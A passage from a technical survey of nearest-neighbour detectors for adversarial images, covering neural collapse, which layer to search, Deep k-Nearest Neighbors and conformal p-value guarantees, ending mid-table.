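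The last tendency follows from the others. Let $h$ be the embedding of an input, $\mu_c$ the mean of class $c$, and $\mu_G$ the average over all $C$ classes. The last layer computes the score $z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$, where $w_c$ is a list of weights and $b_c$ a constant known as the bias. Under full collapse, $w_c = \alpha(\mu_c - \mu_G)$, with the same positive $\alpha$ for every class. Papyan and colleagues show that for a last layer that minimises squared error, the bias is $b_c = 1/C - \alpha(\mu_c - \mu_G)\cdot\mu_G$. Inserting both gives

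$$z_c = \frac{1}{C} + \alpha\,(\mu_c - \mu_G)\cdot(h - \mu_G)$$

The squared distance from the input to the class mean expands to

$$\lVert h - \mu_c \rVert^2 = \lVert h - \mu_G \rVert^2 - 2(\mu_c - \mu_G)\cdot(h - \mu_G) + \lVert \mu_c - \mu_G \rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is the same for every class. The last term is also the same, because the class means are equally far from $\mu_G$. Only the middle term differs, and it contains the same product as the score. The class with the largest product therefore has both the highest score and the nearest mean.

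This result requires the class means to have equal length. For example, suppose three classes have means (4, 0), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), which average to the origin. For an input at (0.5, 1), with $\alpha = 1$ and the constant $1/C$ left out, the scores are 2, 0 and −2, so the network picks the first class. But the input is 3.6 from the first mean and only 2.5 from the second. The first mean is farther away only because it is longer. If it were shortened to the length of the other two, it would be 2.0 from the input and the nearest of the three.

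Classifiers are usually trained with the logarithmic loss instead of squared error. For that case, Papyan and colleagues reach the same conclusion using an earlier theorem about the solution that training approaches when the embeddings are fixed. They also found that the share of test images on which the network and the nearest-mean rule disagreed fell towards zero as training went on.

A neighbour vote compares the input with individual training examples instead of class means. Suppose every training example lies within a distance $r$ of its class mean, and the input is at distance $d_1$ from the nearest mean and $d_2$ from the second nearest. Then every example of the nearest class is at most $d_1 + r$ from the input, and every other example is at least $d_2 - r$ away. If $d_2 - d_1 > 2r$, all $k$ neighbours belong to the nearest class, provided it has at least $k$ examples. As training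 shrinks $r$, more inputs satisfy this condition, and their agreement scores reach 1.

### How general the explanation is

Collapse describes the training examples, but a detector has to judge new inputs. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained several networks on five image datasets and found that the embeddings of test images did not collapse in any of them. New benign inputs remain scattered around the class means. The argument above still holds because it requires only the reference examples to be tightly clustered. A new input can lie well away from every mean and still be clearly closest to one. However, some benign inputs will fall between two clusters, where neither mean is clearly closest.

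Neural collapse is weaker in earlier layers. In a preliminary test on a small network with three hidden layers, Hui and colleagues found the strongest collapse in the last hidden layer and the weakest in the first. Neural collapse therefore explains high agreement in the embedding layer much better than it explains moderate agreement in a layer such as pool5.

Theory gives some reason to expect collapse in modern networks. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that when deep ResNets and transformers are trained with a penalty on large weights, the solutions with the lowest possible loss are approximately collapsed. The approximation improves with depth. The proof does not guarantee that training finds one of these solutions.

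Whether neural collapse occurs seems to depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns the gradient of the loss into changes to the weights. In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran about 3,900 training runs and found collapse with the common optimisers SGD and Adam, but not with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Adam applies weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights, by adding it to the gradient before rescaling the gradient, while AdamW applies it directly to the weights.

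This limit matters because AdamW is a common choice for training transformers, but it may matter less for neighbour votes than for the full theory. In one comparison by Zhao and colleagues, on small pictures of clothing, the spread within classes relative to the distance between them still fell by 97% under AdamW, compared with 99.5% under Adam. The weights aligned much less well with the class means, with a final error of 0.78 under AdamW and 0.29 under Adam. A neighbour search in such a network would still find fairly tight clusters, but there would be less reason to expect the network's output to match the nearest one. Zhao and colleagues did not measure neighbour votes, so it is unknown how much AdamW reduces their agreement with the output.

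### The same geometry under attack

The derivation also applies to adversarial inputs. If the network is fully collapsed and an attack makes a wrong class score highest, that class's mean is also the nearest. The neighbour vote in the embedding layer should then tend to support the wrong answer. This is inferred from the geometry, not measured on detectors, but experiments on attacked embeddings support it.

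Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, used PGD to attack the CIFAR-10 training images of two collapsed networks, changing each pixel by at most 8 on a 0–255 scale. They grouped the attacked images by predicted class and averaged the embeddings in each group. Each average pointed in nearly the same direction as the benign mean of that class, measured from the common centre. The attacks had moved the embeddings from one cluster to close to another, which Su and colleagues call "cluster leaping". They found this surprising because an untargeted attack only has to lower the score of the original class and need not move the input towards any particular other class.

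The attacked embeddings were more scattered than benign ones, and their average distance from the centre varied from class to class. A detector that counts votes would mostly miss these differences, because when the class means are equally long, the nearest mean depends only on the embedding's direction from the centre. An embedding that is too short or too long can therefore still get a unanimous vote. But an attack that stops as soon as the prediction changes leaves the embedding about equally far from two means, where the condition $d_2 - d_1 > 2r$ fails and the vote may be split.

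In the early layers of the same networks, the nearest class mean was still that of the original class for about 40% of attacked images. A detector that searches only the embedding layer cannot use this information.

### Ordinary mistakes

The agreement score is much worse at detecting a network's mistakes on benign inputs than at detecting attacks. In their OverFeat test, Carrara and colleagues included 999 unaltered validation images that the network had misclassified, one from each class in which it made a mistake. The distance-weighted vote share on whitened pool5 representations separated attacked images from correctly classified ones with 85.0% accuracy, but its accuracy on these natural errors was only 63.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The low threshold of about 0.002 caught only about 10% of them.

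The output and the neighbours usually agree on benign inputs, probably because natural errors arise earlier in the network than adversarial ones. If a husky looks like a wolf, its representation probably lies among those of wolves well before the last layer, so the output and the neighbour vote are both "wolf". An attack is optimised to change the output, and can leave the representation at pool5 closer to the original class.

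In Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, a Wide-ResNet misclassified about 478 of 10,000 test images. The neighbours chose a different class from the network for only about 17 of these, and for about 10 of the correctly classified images. The chance of an error is therefore more than half when the two disagree, compared with 5% overall, but flagging only disagreements would miss over 95% of the errors.

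The vote share carries more information than the winning class, because the predicted class can win narrowly. This may be why natural errors were easier to find in later layers. OverFeat's best result on errors was 72.0%, from rank weights on whitened fc6 representations. In InceptionV3, the distance-weighted score on errors rose from 69.5% at the layer best for attacks to 79.0% at the last layer tested, where detection of the stronger attack had fallen almost to chance. An image that lies between two classes has mixed neighbours even in a late layer, while a strong attack can push its input well inside the wrong class. The InceptionV3 figures are probably too favourable, though, since Carrara and colleagues attribute them to images with added random noise, which produced many errors that were easy to spot.

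Other comparisons confirm that finding errors and finding attacks are different tasks. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019), the largest softmax value, the trust score and a new detector performed about equally well on natural errors. On BIM attacks in one experiment, the softmax value had an AUC of 14.4%, the trust score 56.1% and the new detector 97.6%. The softmax value's AUC was far below 50% because the network was usually more confident on attacked images than on benign ones.

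For natural errors alone, neighbours may offer little that the softmax output does not. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared several confidence measures, including the trust score, on six medical image datasets, and none outperformed the plain softmax value. But in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022), a scoring function that learns to combine the classifier's output with information about the neighbours detected errors better than either source alone or the trust score.

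An operator therefore cannot tell from a low agreement score whether an input is an attack or a benign input that the network misclassified. This is unimportant if the system only declines to answer, but it matters more for the proposal by Carrara and colleagues to block any source whose images have a low average score, because a user who uploads many difficult but genuine photographs could also be blocked.

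## How an attack pulls the output away from the neighbours

An attacked photograph of a school bus still looks like a school bus, even if the network's output is "ostrich". Papernot and McDaniel base their detector on this mismatch. The image starts out in its original class and ends up in another, so at least one layer must have moved its representation closer to examples of the wrong class. Before that move, most neighbours should still have the original label, while afterwards they have the wrong label that the network outputs. A detector therefore needs a layer late enough to group images by class, but early enough that the attack has not yet changed the neighbours.

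Carrara and colleagues give two reasons to expect such a layer. The usual attacks target the final output, not the hidden representations. Hidden representations also work well for finding images that people see as similar, so an image that has barely changed to the eye should keep similar neighbours. The second reason can't hold at every layer, because the last layer computes the wrong class from one of these representations.

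The argument assumes that some layers group images by class before the neighbours change, and that the attack does not target those layers. An attacker who knows about the detector can break the second assumption. Whether the first holds depends on the network and the images.

### How early a network groups images by class

Papernot and McDaniel treat an input as belonging to the correct class "by definition" before the first layer. The image does show that class, but its nearest neighbours at that stage may belong to other classes. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues followed the neighbours of 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes through ResNet152, a 152-layer classifier. As raw pixels, the photographs fell mainly into a light group and a dark group. The average share of an image's 30 nearest neighbours from its own class stayed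 near zero for most of the network, reached 0.10 at layer 142, and then rose to 0.72 within the last few layers. Other ResNet and VGG networks showed the same late jump.

With 300 equally large classes, randomly drawn neighbours would give a share of about 0.003, so even 0.10 is about thirty times chance. But 0.10 is an average. At layer 142, most images had few or no neighbours of their own class, while a minority had many. A benign image with no such neighbours already has a low agreement score, so the score can't be used to detect an attack on it at that layer.

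Much earlier layers have a further problem, because a neighbour vote there would depend heavily on the same few images, whatever the input. At layer 34, a single image was among the nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 photographs. The images that turned up this often were mostly simple, such as dots or blobs on a plain background.

The classes also separate in stages. An image's nearest neighbours first share its broad attributes, and only in later layers do they share its class. An attack that changes the output from a dog breed to a truck might therefore be detectable at an earlier layer than one that changes it to another breed, although Doimo and colleagues did not study attacks.

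### The layer sweep on InceptionV3

Carrara and colleagues measured the trade-off by running their detector on twelve layers of InceptionV3. They took 1,000 labelled images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and removed any that the network misclassified. They attacked the rest with FGSM, in a single step of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and with an iterative version that took 20 steps of size 1 within the same overall limit. Both attacks targeted a randomly chosen class. The benign inputs included copies with random noise of up to 16 per pixel, so the detector could not succeed just by spotting noise. They averaged each layer's grids, as with pool5 in OverFeat, and then used PCA to reduce the result to 256 numbers.

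The table gives the equal error rate accuracy of the distance-weighted score for eight of the layers, in per cent.

| Layer, from early to late | One-step attack | Iterative attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| maxpool 5a | 58.3 | 60.9 | 59.8 |
| mixed 5d | 63.8 | 68.8 | 66.6 |
| mixed 6b | 68.0 | 80.0 | 74.8 |
| mixed 6d | 71.6 | 85.0 | 79.2 |
| mixed 6e | 72.8 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| mixed 7a | 74.4 | 78.3 | 76.7 |
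| mixed 7b | 74.4 | 71.4 | 72.7 |
| mixed 7c | 74.5 | 52.8 | 62.2 |

The results for the iterative attack fit the argument well. Accuracy is low in the early layers, whose representations carry little information about class. It peaks at mixed 6d, drops 9.5 points at mixed 6e, partly recovers at mixed 7a, and then falls almost to chance at the last layer, where the neighbours support the attacked class about as strongly as they support correct predictions on benign images. Against the one-step attack, accuracy keeps rising slowly up to the last layer.

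The best layer depends on the attack because attacks differ in how far they push the late representations. The iterative attack recalculates its direction after every step and can keep raising the target class's score after the prediction has changed. By the last layer, the representation closely resembles those of the target class. A single-step attack changes the output but apparently leaves many images outside the new class's neighbourhood even at the last layer, so the detector still benefits from that layer's better grouping of classes. OverFeat showed a similar split, with FGSM easiest to detect in the last two hidden layers and the more carefully optimised L-BFGS attack easiest to detect in pool5.

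The argument does not explain why the stronger attack was easier to detect at mixed 6d, by 13 points. One possible reason is that the attacks led to different kinds of classes. Carrara and colleagues kept every attacked image whose predicted class had changed, even if the new class was not the target. The iterative attack probably reached its random target more often, and a random target seldom resembles the original class. The single-step attack may more often have ended in a similar class, where the agreement score is weakest. The accuracies alone cannot confirm this.

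Weighting the votes by distance mattered more in the early layers than it had on OverFeat's pool5. With equal weights, accuracy at maxpool 5a was close to chance, at 50.1% for the one-step attack and 51.9% for the iterative one. Distance weights raised both figures by more than eight points, whereas at mixed 6d they added only 0.7 and 2.0 points. The little class information in the early layers seems to come from the very nearest images.

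### Following the neighbours from layer to layer

In *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022) measured the change of neighbours directly, rather than inferring it from detection accuracy. For each attacked image, they searched for nearest neighbours only among training images of the original and the attacked class, and recorded the share of neighbours from the original class at each layer. They used two small networks for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10.

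Under PGD, almost all the neighbours in two of the networks came from the attacked class after several layers. In the third, a convolutional network for digits, this happened only at the end. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, images often still had more neighbours from the original class than from the attacked class near the last hidden layer. For those images, the decisive change happens when the class scores are computed or just before, so a detector could use even a very late layer.

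Pócoš and colleagues sort the attacks by norm, with PGD limiting the largest change to any pixel and Carlini–Wagner minimising the $\ell_2$ change. But of the two, only Carlini–Wagner aims for the smallest change that works, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of norm and aim. The aim seems the more likely cause of the difference in results, because another attack, which minimises the sum of all pixel changes, behaved much like Carlini–Wagner.

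Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019), in *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, found that stronger attacks also change the neighbours in earlier layers. They classified MNIST digits by their nearest neighbours in several layers of VGG16, an image classifier. The table shows the percentage classified correctly. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a large limit.

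| Layer | Benign | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 98.9 | 44.5 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 26.4 | 7.6 |
| 13 | 96.8 | 23.3 | 4.8 |

At layer 4, the neighbours gave the correct class for 95.5% of benign digits and 69.2% of those attacked with FGSM. The digits grouped by class much earlier than images did in ResNet152 on ImageNet, as expected for such simple images. The attacks also took effect early, and by layer 7 more than half of the FGSM images and over 80% of the PGD images had lost their original class.

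In the early layers, an attacked image lands among examples of many classes, and the later layers then narrow these down to the wrong one. Its neighbours can therefore stop belonging to the original class before they belong to the wrong one. Papernot and McDaniel counted the different labels among an input's 75 nearest neighbours in each layer of a network that classified traffic signs into 43 classes. The number fell from the first layers to the last for both benign and attacked signs, but in the early layers attacked signs had more different labels among their neighbours than benign ones did.

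Papernot and McDaniel also counted the neighbours whose label matched the network's prediction, because the number of different labels among the neighbours does not identify the most common class. If all 75 neighbours are stop signs, that number is 1, whether or not the input is a stop sign. Attacked signs had fewer matching neighbours than benign ones under all three attacks they tried, and particularly few under Carlini–Wagner.

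This difference affects how often the neighbours recover the original class. When Papernot and McDaniel classified the attacked signs using the neighbours from all layers together, they got the correct class for 74.5% of the Carlini–Wagner images, but only 22.3% of the FGSM images and 13.6% of the BIM images. They suggest that BIM adds some real characteristics of the wrong class, which would also help to explain why its images often fool other networks. They propose measuring an attack's strength by how many of an image's neighbours it replaces with ones from the wrong class.

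*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also traces the problem to the early layers, before representations become specific to a class. Attacked inputs already produced unusual features there, and retraining only these layers was enough to make a network robust. This fits the change-of-neighbours argument if the attack distorts the early representations without yet moving them into another class. However, it means that an attack can affect a layer it does not target.

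### A few large shifts

Papernot and McDaniel describe a small change that the layers gradually magnify. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, assume that most of the growth happens at only a few steps between consecutive layers. Let $z_k(x)$ be the representation of a benign input at layer $k$, $z_k(x')$ that of its attacked version, and $D_k$ the number of entries in each. The size of the change at layer $k$, and its growth from that layer to the next, are

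$$d_k = \frac{\lVert z_k(x') - z_k(x) \rVert_2^2}{D_k}, \qquad A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k}$$

The exact definition of $A_k$ adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. For each step, Yun and colleagues also estimate a bound $b_k$ on the growth that harmless edits cause. The assumption is that at least one $A_k$ exceeds its bound and that the few largest $A_k$ make up a substantial share of the sum of all $A_k$.

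For example, suppose the change has size 0.010 in the pixels and 0.012, 0.013, 0.065 and 0.070 in the next four layers. The growth factors are 1.2, 1.1, 5.0 and 1.1. If the bound is 2 at every step, only the third step exceeds it, and that step accounts for 60% of the sum of the four factors.

Yun and colleagues tested the assumption on all twelve combinations of four networks and three datasets. They compared attacks (FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack) with random crops, flips and noise. At least one step exceeded its bound for an average of 87.5% of the attacked images and 3.6% of the harmlessly edited ones. For attacked images, the largest growth factor made up 70% of the sum.

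The first result is strong evidence that attacks cause abnormal growth somewhere in the network. The 70% figure is harder to interpret because it uses the growth factors without dividing them by their bounds. A layer that enlarges every change, harmless or not, would also raise this share. Yun and colleagues call the assumption an empirical hypothesis that depends on the setting. Some Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack images stayed within the bounds at every step.

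These results support the older view that an attack affects some layers more than others, and they suggest that the change grows more abruptly than gradual magnification would produce. But they measure the size of the change, while a neighbour vote depends on its direction. The neighbours may therefore change at a different step from the one with the largest growth. An image can shift a long way and stay among neighbours of its original class, or move to another class after a small shift if it was already near the border.

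The measurement also requires the benign original, which a detector does not have. Yun and colleagues built a detector from the idea, but it uses no neighbours. One of its two tests reconstructs the earlier layers' representations from that of the last hidden layer, and flags an input if large errors are concentrated in a few layers.

### Paths through the layers

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, stay closer to the original argument, but replace the neighbours with class averages. After each block of layers, they average the representations of each class's training images and scale this centroid to length 1. The sequence of centroids is the class's feature path. For a new input, they compute the cosine similarity $s_c^l$ to the centroid of every class $c$ after every block $l$, and combine the results with weights $\omega_l$:

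$$S_c = \sum_l \omega_l \, s_c^l$$

The detector flags the input if even the highest $S_c$ is below a threshold. A benign input should stay close to one class in every block. An attacked input starts close to its original class and ends close to a new one, so neither class gets a high score. With three equally weighted blocks, a benign input with similarities of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95 to its class scores 0.83. An attacked input might have similarities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 to its original class and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 to the new class, which makes its highest score 0.53.

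Sun and colleagues tested detection on CIFAR-10 against AutoPGD, a self-tuning version of PGD. They report detection figures of 80.3% for a ResNet-20 trained to have tight clusters in several late layers and 82.8% for an ordinary ResNet-18, so tight clusters were evidently not necessary. They then reclassified the flagged images by an equal vote of blocks 2, 3 and 4, with each block voting for the class with the most similar centroid. This raised accuracy on attacked images from about 5% to 44.2% for ResNet-20 and 46.1% for ResNet-18. Accuracy on benign images fell from about 92% to 82.8% and 80.0% respectively, because the detector also flags some benign images and the middle blocks classify them less well.

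These results agree with the older finding that middle layers often still indicate the original class when the output no longer does, and they are close to what Su and colleagues found in early layers. However, the middle blocks did not give the right class for more than half of the attacked images, so they are much better for flagging a possible attack than for correcting the prediction.

The feature-path score also differs from a neighbour vote because it ignores the network's prediction. Sun and colleagues leave out the last blocks, where neural collapse makes almost every input resemble some class. An attacked image that stays close to its original class until those blocks would therefore get a high score and pass. In the earlier layers, the vote share for the predicted class would be low, so a neighbour-based detector would flag the image.

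### Choosing a layer

For a detector that counts neighbours' votes, the evidence favours a layer deep enough that the classes have begun to separate, but earlier than the layers where a strong attack makes the neighbours' votes match the output. An operator can find the lower end of this range with benign inputs alone, by checking at which layers the predicted class gets clearly more votes than expected by chance. Finding the upper end requires attacked inputs, including some from a strong iterative attack, because a weak attack can make the last layers look more reliable than they are.

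In the InceptionV3 sweep, a defender who tested only the one-step attack would choose the last layer, which detects that attack with 74.5% accuracy but the iterative attack with only 52.8%. Mixed 6d has the best average accuracy, while Mixed 7a has the best worst case, with 74.4% against the one-step attack and 78.3% against the iterative one. If the defender does not know which attack to expect, the worst case is probably the better basis for choosing a layer.

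The choice of layers in this procedure still depends on the attacks the defender happened to test, which is a weakness because a new attack may change the neighbours at a different layer. Carrara and colleagues compared the layers on the same attacks they report results for. Sun and colleagues chose blocks 2, 3 and 4 because these classified attacked images best, and they also used attacked images to set their threshold.

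In *Unity is strength*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021) show that the best layer for detection can vary with the attack. They tested three scores that measure how unusual a representation is, without comparing neighbours' labels with the prediction. In DenseNet, another image classifier, the middle layers were best against FGSM and the last layer against BIM. For DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, the best layer depended on the dataset.

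For iterative attacks, this is the reverse of the InceptionV3 result, probably because the two results use different kinds of score. A strongly attacked image can have an unusual representation in the last layer even when all its neighbours support the attacked class. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compared six general-purpose anomaly detectors on 16 attacks and also found that features from the last hidden layer worked better than those from all hidden layers joined together. A layer that suits one kind of score may therefore be a poor choice for another.

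Craighero and colleagues also tested detectors on a different attack from the one used to fit them. One detector uses the distances to an input's neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the data have around it, and gives each layer a learned weight. On CIFAR-100 images attacked with BIM, it had an AUC of 98.1% when its settings and weights had been fitted on BIM. When they had been fitted on FGSM, the AUC was 31.5%, so attacked images usually looked less suspicious than benign ones. A second detector, based on distances to class averages, lost only one percentage point of AUC in the same test. Craighero and colleagues still warn that choosing layer weights for unknown attacks may be "unfeasible".

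A detector can give several layers equal weight instead of relying on one. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) does this for models that process both images and text, on the grounds that any single layer misses certain attacks. Its detector averages one score per layer and uses a threshold set on benign inputs alone.

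## Combining the votes of several layers

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, Papernot and McDaniel's method, gives every layer the same weight. It finds neighbours in all of a network's layers, counts those whose labels differ from a given class, and compares that count with the counts for ordinary inputs. This gives a p-value, so an operator can set the threshold by choosing what share of benign inputs the detector may wrongly reject. Raghuram and colleagues also use p-values, but compute them separately for each layer and each predicted class.

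### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors step by step

The method needs a trained network with $l$ layers, its training images as the reference set, and a calibration set of labelled benign images. The calibration images must not come from the training data. A training image would be its own nearest neighbour, and the network has already learned its label, so that label would have unusually strong support. New benign inputs would look suspicious by comparison.

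For a new input $x$, the method works as follows:

1. The network processes $x$, and the method records the representation at every layer.
2. In each layer $\lambda$, the method finds the $k$ training images whose representations are closest by cosine distance. It collects their labels in a list, $\Omega_\lambda$.
3. For every class $j$, it computes the nonconformity, the number of neighbours in all layers whose label is not $j$:

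$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \left|\{i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j\}\right|$$

4. It turns each nonconformity into a p-value, the share of calibration scores that are at least as large:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \ge \alpha(x, j)\}|}{|A|}$$

5. It predicts the class with the largest p-value. The credibility of the prediction is that p-value, and its confidence is 1 minus the second-largest p-value.

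The set $A$ holds each calibration image's nonconformity score for its correct class. The method computes these scores once, before it processes any new input.

Step 2 could be slow, because early layers can produce tens of thousands of numbers per image. Papernot and McDaniel use locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts representations into buckets so that similar ones tend to land together. The method then measures distances only to training images that share a bucket with the input. A simple scheme for cosine distance draws random planes through the origin and records which side of each plane a representation is on. With ten planes, two representations 30 degrees apart have a 16% chance of being on the same side of every plane, compared with 0.1% for two that are 90 degrees apart. Papernot and McDaniel use a more efficient scheme, but any such search can miss some of the true neighbours.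 These misses do not bias the p-values, because the search for the calibration images' neighbours has the same flaw.

Step 3 gives a nonconformity measure, which *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) describes as a measure of how different a new example is from old ones. The measure used here is closely related to the agreement score of Carrara and colleagues. Class $j$'s average vote share over all layers, weighted equally, is $1 - \alpha(x, j)/(lk)$.

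A p-value of 0.04 for "stop sign" means that 4% of the calibration images had at least as many neighbours with labels different from their own as the input has with labels other than "stop sign". It does not mean that the input has a 4% chance of being a stop sign. The p-value never rises as nonconformity rises, so the predicted class is the one with the most votes over all layers, unless the highest p-value is tied. This happens, for example, when an input is so unusual that every class has a p-value of zero.

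Confidence and credibility can differ widely. Suppose a digit classifier receives a picture of a letter, and the p-values are 0.01 for "4" and 0 for every other digit. The confidence is 1, because no other digit is plausible, but the credibility is only 0.01, because "4" is hardly plausible either. Papernot and McDaniel found high confidence on most inputs, so they concentrated on credibility.

### Why the threshold limits false alarms

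An operator who rejects every input with credibility at or below a threshold $\varepsilon$ will reject at most about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of benign inputs, provided that those inputs are exchangeable with the calibration images. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable if it is equally likely to appear in any order. Images are exchangeable if they are drawn independently from the same source, or at random without replacement from one pool.

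Take 750 calibration images and one new benign image, and compute the nonconformity of each with its correct class. Nothing distinguishes the new image from the others, so its score is equally likely to have any of the 751 ranks. If there are no ties, the chance that it is among the 37 highest is 37/751, or 4.9%. The general result requires the p-value to count the new score as well:

$$p = \frac{1 + |\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \ge \alpha(x, y)\}|}{|A| + 1}, \qquad P(p \le \varepsilon) \le \varepsilon$$

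where $y$ is the correct class of $x$. The credibility is the largest p-value of any class, so it is never smaller than the p-value of the correct class. If the credibility is at or below $\varepsilon$, the correct class's p-value must be too, and that happens for at most a share $\varepsilon$ of benign inputs.

Papernot and McDaniel's formula leaves out both additions of 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that an exact guarantee needs them, because otherwise a benign input can have a p-value of exactly zero. With 750 calibration scores and a threshold of 5%, leaving them out raises the limit on false alarms by a negligible amount, to 5.06%. With ten scores, the limit would rise to 9.1%.

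The limit also holds only on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a formula for how much the true rate varies from one calibration set to another. For 750 scores without ties and a threshold of 5%, the formula implies a false alarm rate between about 3.5% and 6.6% for 95% of calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, consider an average guarantee too weak for an operator who has a single calibration set and many inputs to test. They construct stricter p-values that hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but can detect fewer outliers.

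The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of benign input. If one traffic sign makes up 2% of the images, a detector could reject every picture of it and still keep its overall false alarm rate below 5%. An operator could avoid this by calibrating each class separately, but that takes much more data. Papernot and McDaniel's 850 calibration images for 43 traffic signs come to about 20 per sign. With 20 scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, so a threshold of 5% would reject only inputs whose nonconformity score is higher than all 20.

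### Why nothing follows for attacked inputs

An attacked input is not exchangeable with the calibration images, because someone has chosen it for its effect on the network. The guarantee therefore sets no minimum on the share of attacks the method catches. It would hold even if the nonconformity were a random number unrelated to the image, in which case the detector would reject about 5% of benign inputs, as guaranteed, and about 5% of attacked ones. Any ability to detect attacks has to come from the neighbours, and only experiments can measure it.

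Statisticians use the same p-values to build prediction sets, which list every class with a p-value above $\varepsilon$. For benign inputs, the set includes the correct class at least about $1 - \varepsilon$ of the time. *DANCE* (2026) uses Deep k-Nearest Neighbors as a baseline for building these sets. On pet photographs in 37 classes, the sets from Deep k-Nearest Neighbors averaged 1.37 classes and contained the correct class 97.0% of the time. DANCE's sets were smaller, averaging 1.09 classes, and contained the correct class 96.3% of the time.

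Attacks break this guarantee too. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reports that under worst-case changes, prediction sets contain the correct class far less often than promised. Several recent papers try to restore the promise:

- *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) follows an approach that Gendler and colleagues introduced in 2022. It replaces each score with a proven bound on what the score could become under any change of limited size.
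- *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) attacks the calibration images as well, and proves that a stronger attack on them never makes the sets less reliable on test inputs.
- *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that exchangeability does not require unaltered images. Calibration and test images can both be attacked ones, as long as they remain exchangeable with each other.

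These methods help keep the original class in the prediction set, whereas a detector needs to reject the attacked class as implausible. Accepting more classes to keep the original one can make that harder, so a guarantee about keeping the original class does not ensure that a detector will catch attacks.

### An example with four layers

Suppose a network has four layers and $k = 75$, so each input has 300 neighbours in total. An attack has changed the network's output, and the votes are as follows.

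| Layer | Attacked class | Original class | All other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 60 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 | 15 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| 4 | 74 | 1 | 0 |
| Total votes | 126 | 141 | 33 |
| Nonconformity | 174 | 159 | at least 267 each |

In the last layer, the neighbours support the attacked class almost unanimously. Over all four layers, the original class still has 15 more votes.

Now suppose that 90 of the 750 calibration scores are 159 or higher, that 30 are 174 or higher, and that none reaches 267. The p-values are

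$$p_{\text{original}} = \frac{90}{750} = 0.12, \qquad p_{\text{attacked}} = \frac{30}{750} = 0.04$$

and zero for all other classes. The method predicts the original class with a credibility of 0.12 and a confidence of 0.96. At a threshold of 0.05, it accepts the input.

The verdict depends on how much disagreement is normal among benign images. On an easier dataset, they would have fewer neighbours from other classes, and perhaps only 15 calibration scores would reach 159 and 6 would reach 174. The p-values would then be 0.02 and 0.008, and the same input would fail the threshold.

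### Testing the network's class instead

In the first version of the example, the method accepts an input even though the network and the neighbours disagree on its class. The network outputs the attacked class, but the credibility of 0.12 is the p-value of the original class. Credibility is the highest p-value of any class, so it measures the neighbours' support for the class they favour most, even if the network outputs a different one.

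The gap can be much wider. Suppose an attack stops as soon as the output changes, and the original class gets 75, 75, 74 and 40 votes in the four layers while the attacked class gets 0, 0, 1 and 35. The original class then has a nonconformity of 36, which might give it a p-value of 0.6, and the attacked class has a nonconformity of 264 and a p-value close to zero. This input would easily pass a credibility threshold.

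This is harmless if the system adopts the neighbours' prediction, which is correct, but it is a problem if the system keeps the network's output and uses credibility only as an alarm, or if the operator wants to know that someone is attacking. In those cases, the detector should test $p_c(x)$, the p-value of the class with the largest softmax value. In the four-layer example, $p_c(x)$ is 0.04, so a threshold of 0.05 rejects the input.

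The change slightly weakens the limit on false alarms. Benign inputs that the network classifies correctly but the test rejects make up at most about a share $\varepsilon$ of all benign inputs, because their predicted class is the correct class. The test can also reject benign inputs that the network misclassifies, which most operators would welcome. An operator who wants to limit all rejections of benign inputs to $\varepsilon$ can recompute the calibration scores using each calibration image's predicted class instead of its correct one. The new input and the calibration images then go through the same procedure, so the argument from exchangeability applies again.

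### Results on digits and traffic signs

Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on MNIST, SVHN and the traffic sign dataset GTSRB. They chose $k = 75$ and the size of the calibration set by a grid search, and held out 750 test images for calibration on MNIST and SVHN and 850 on GTSRB. Their networks had four layers for MNIST and SVHN and five for GTSRB. All three attacks in the table were detector-blind. The figures are the percentages of images assigned their original class.

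| Dataset | Images | Network alone | Deep k-Nearest Neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
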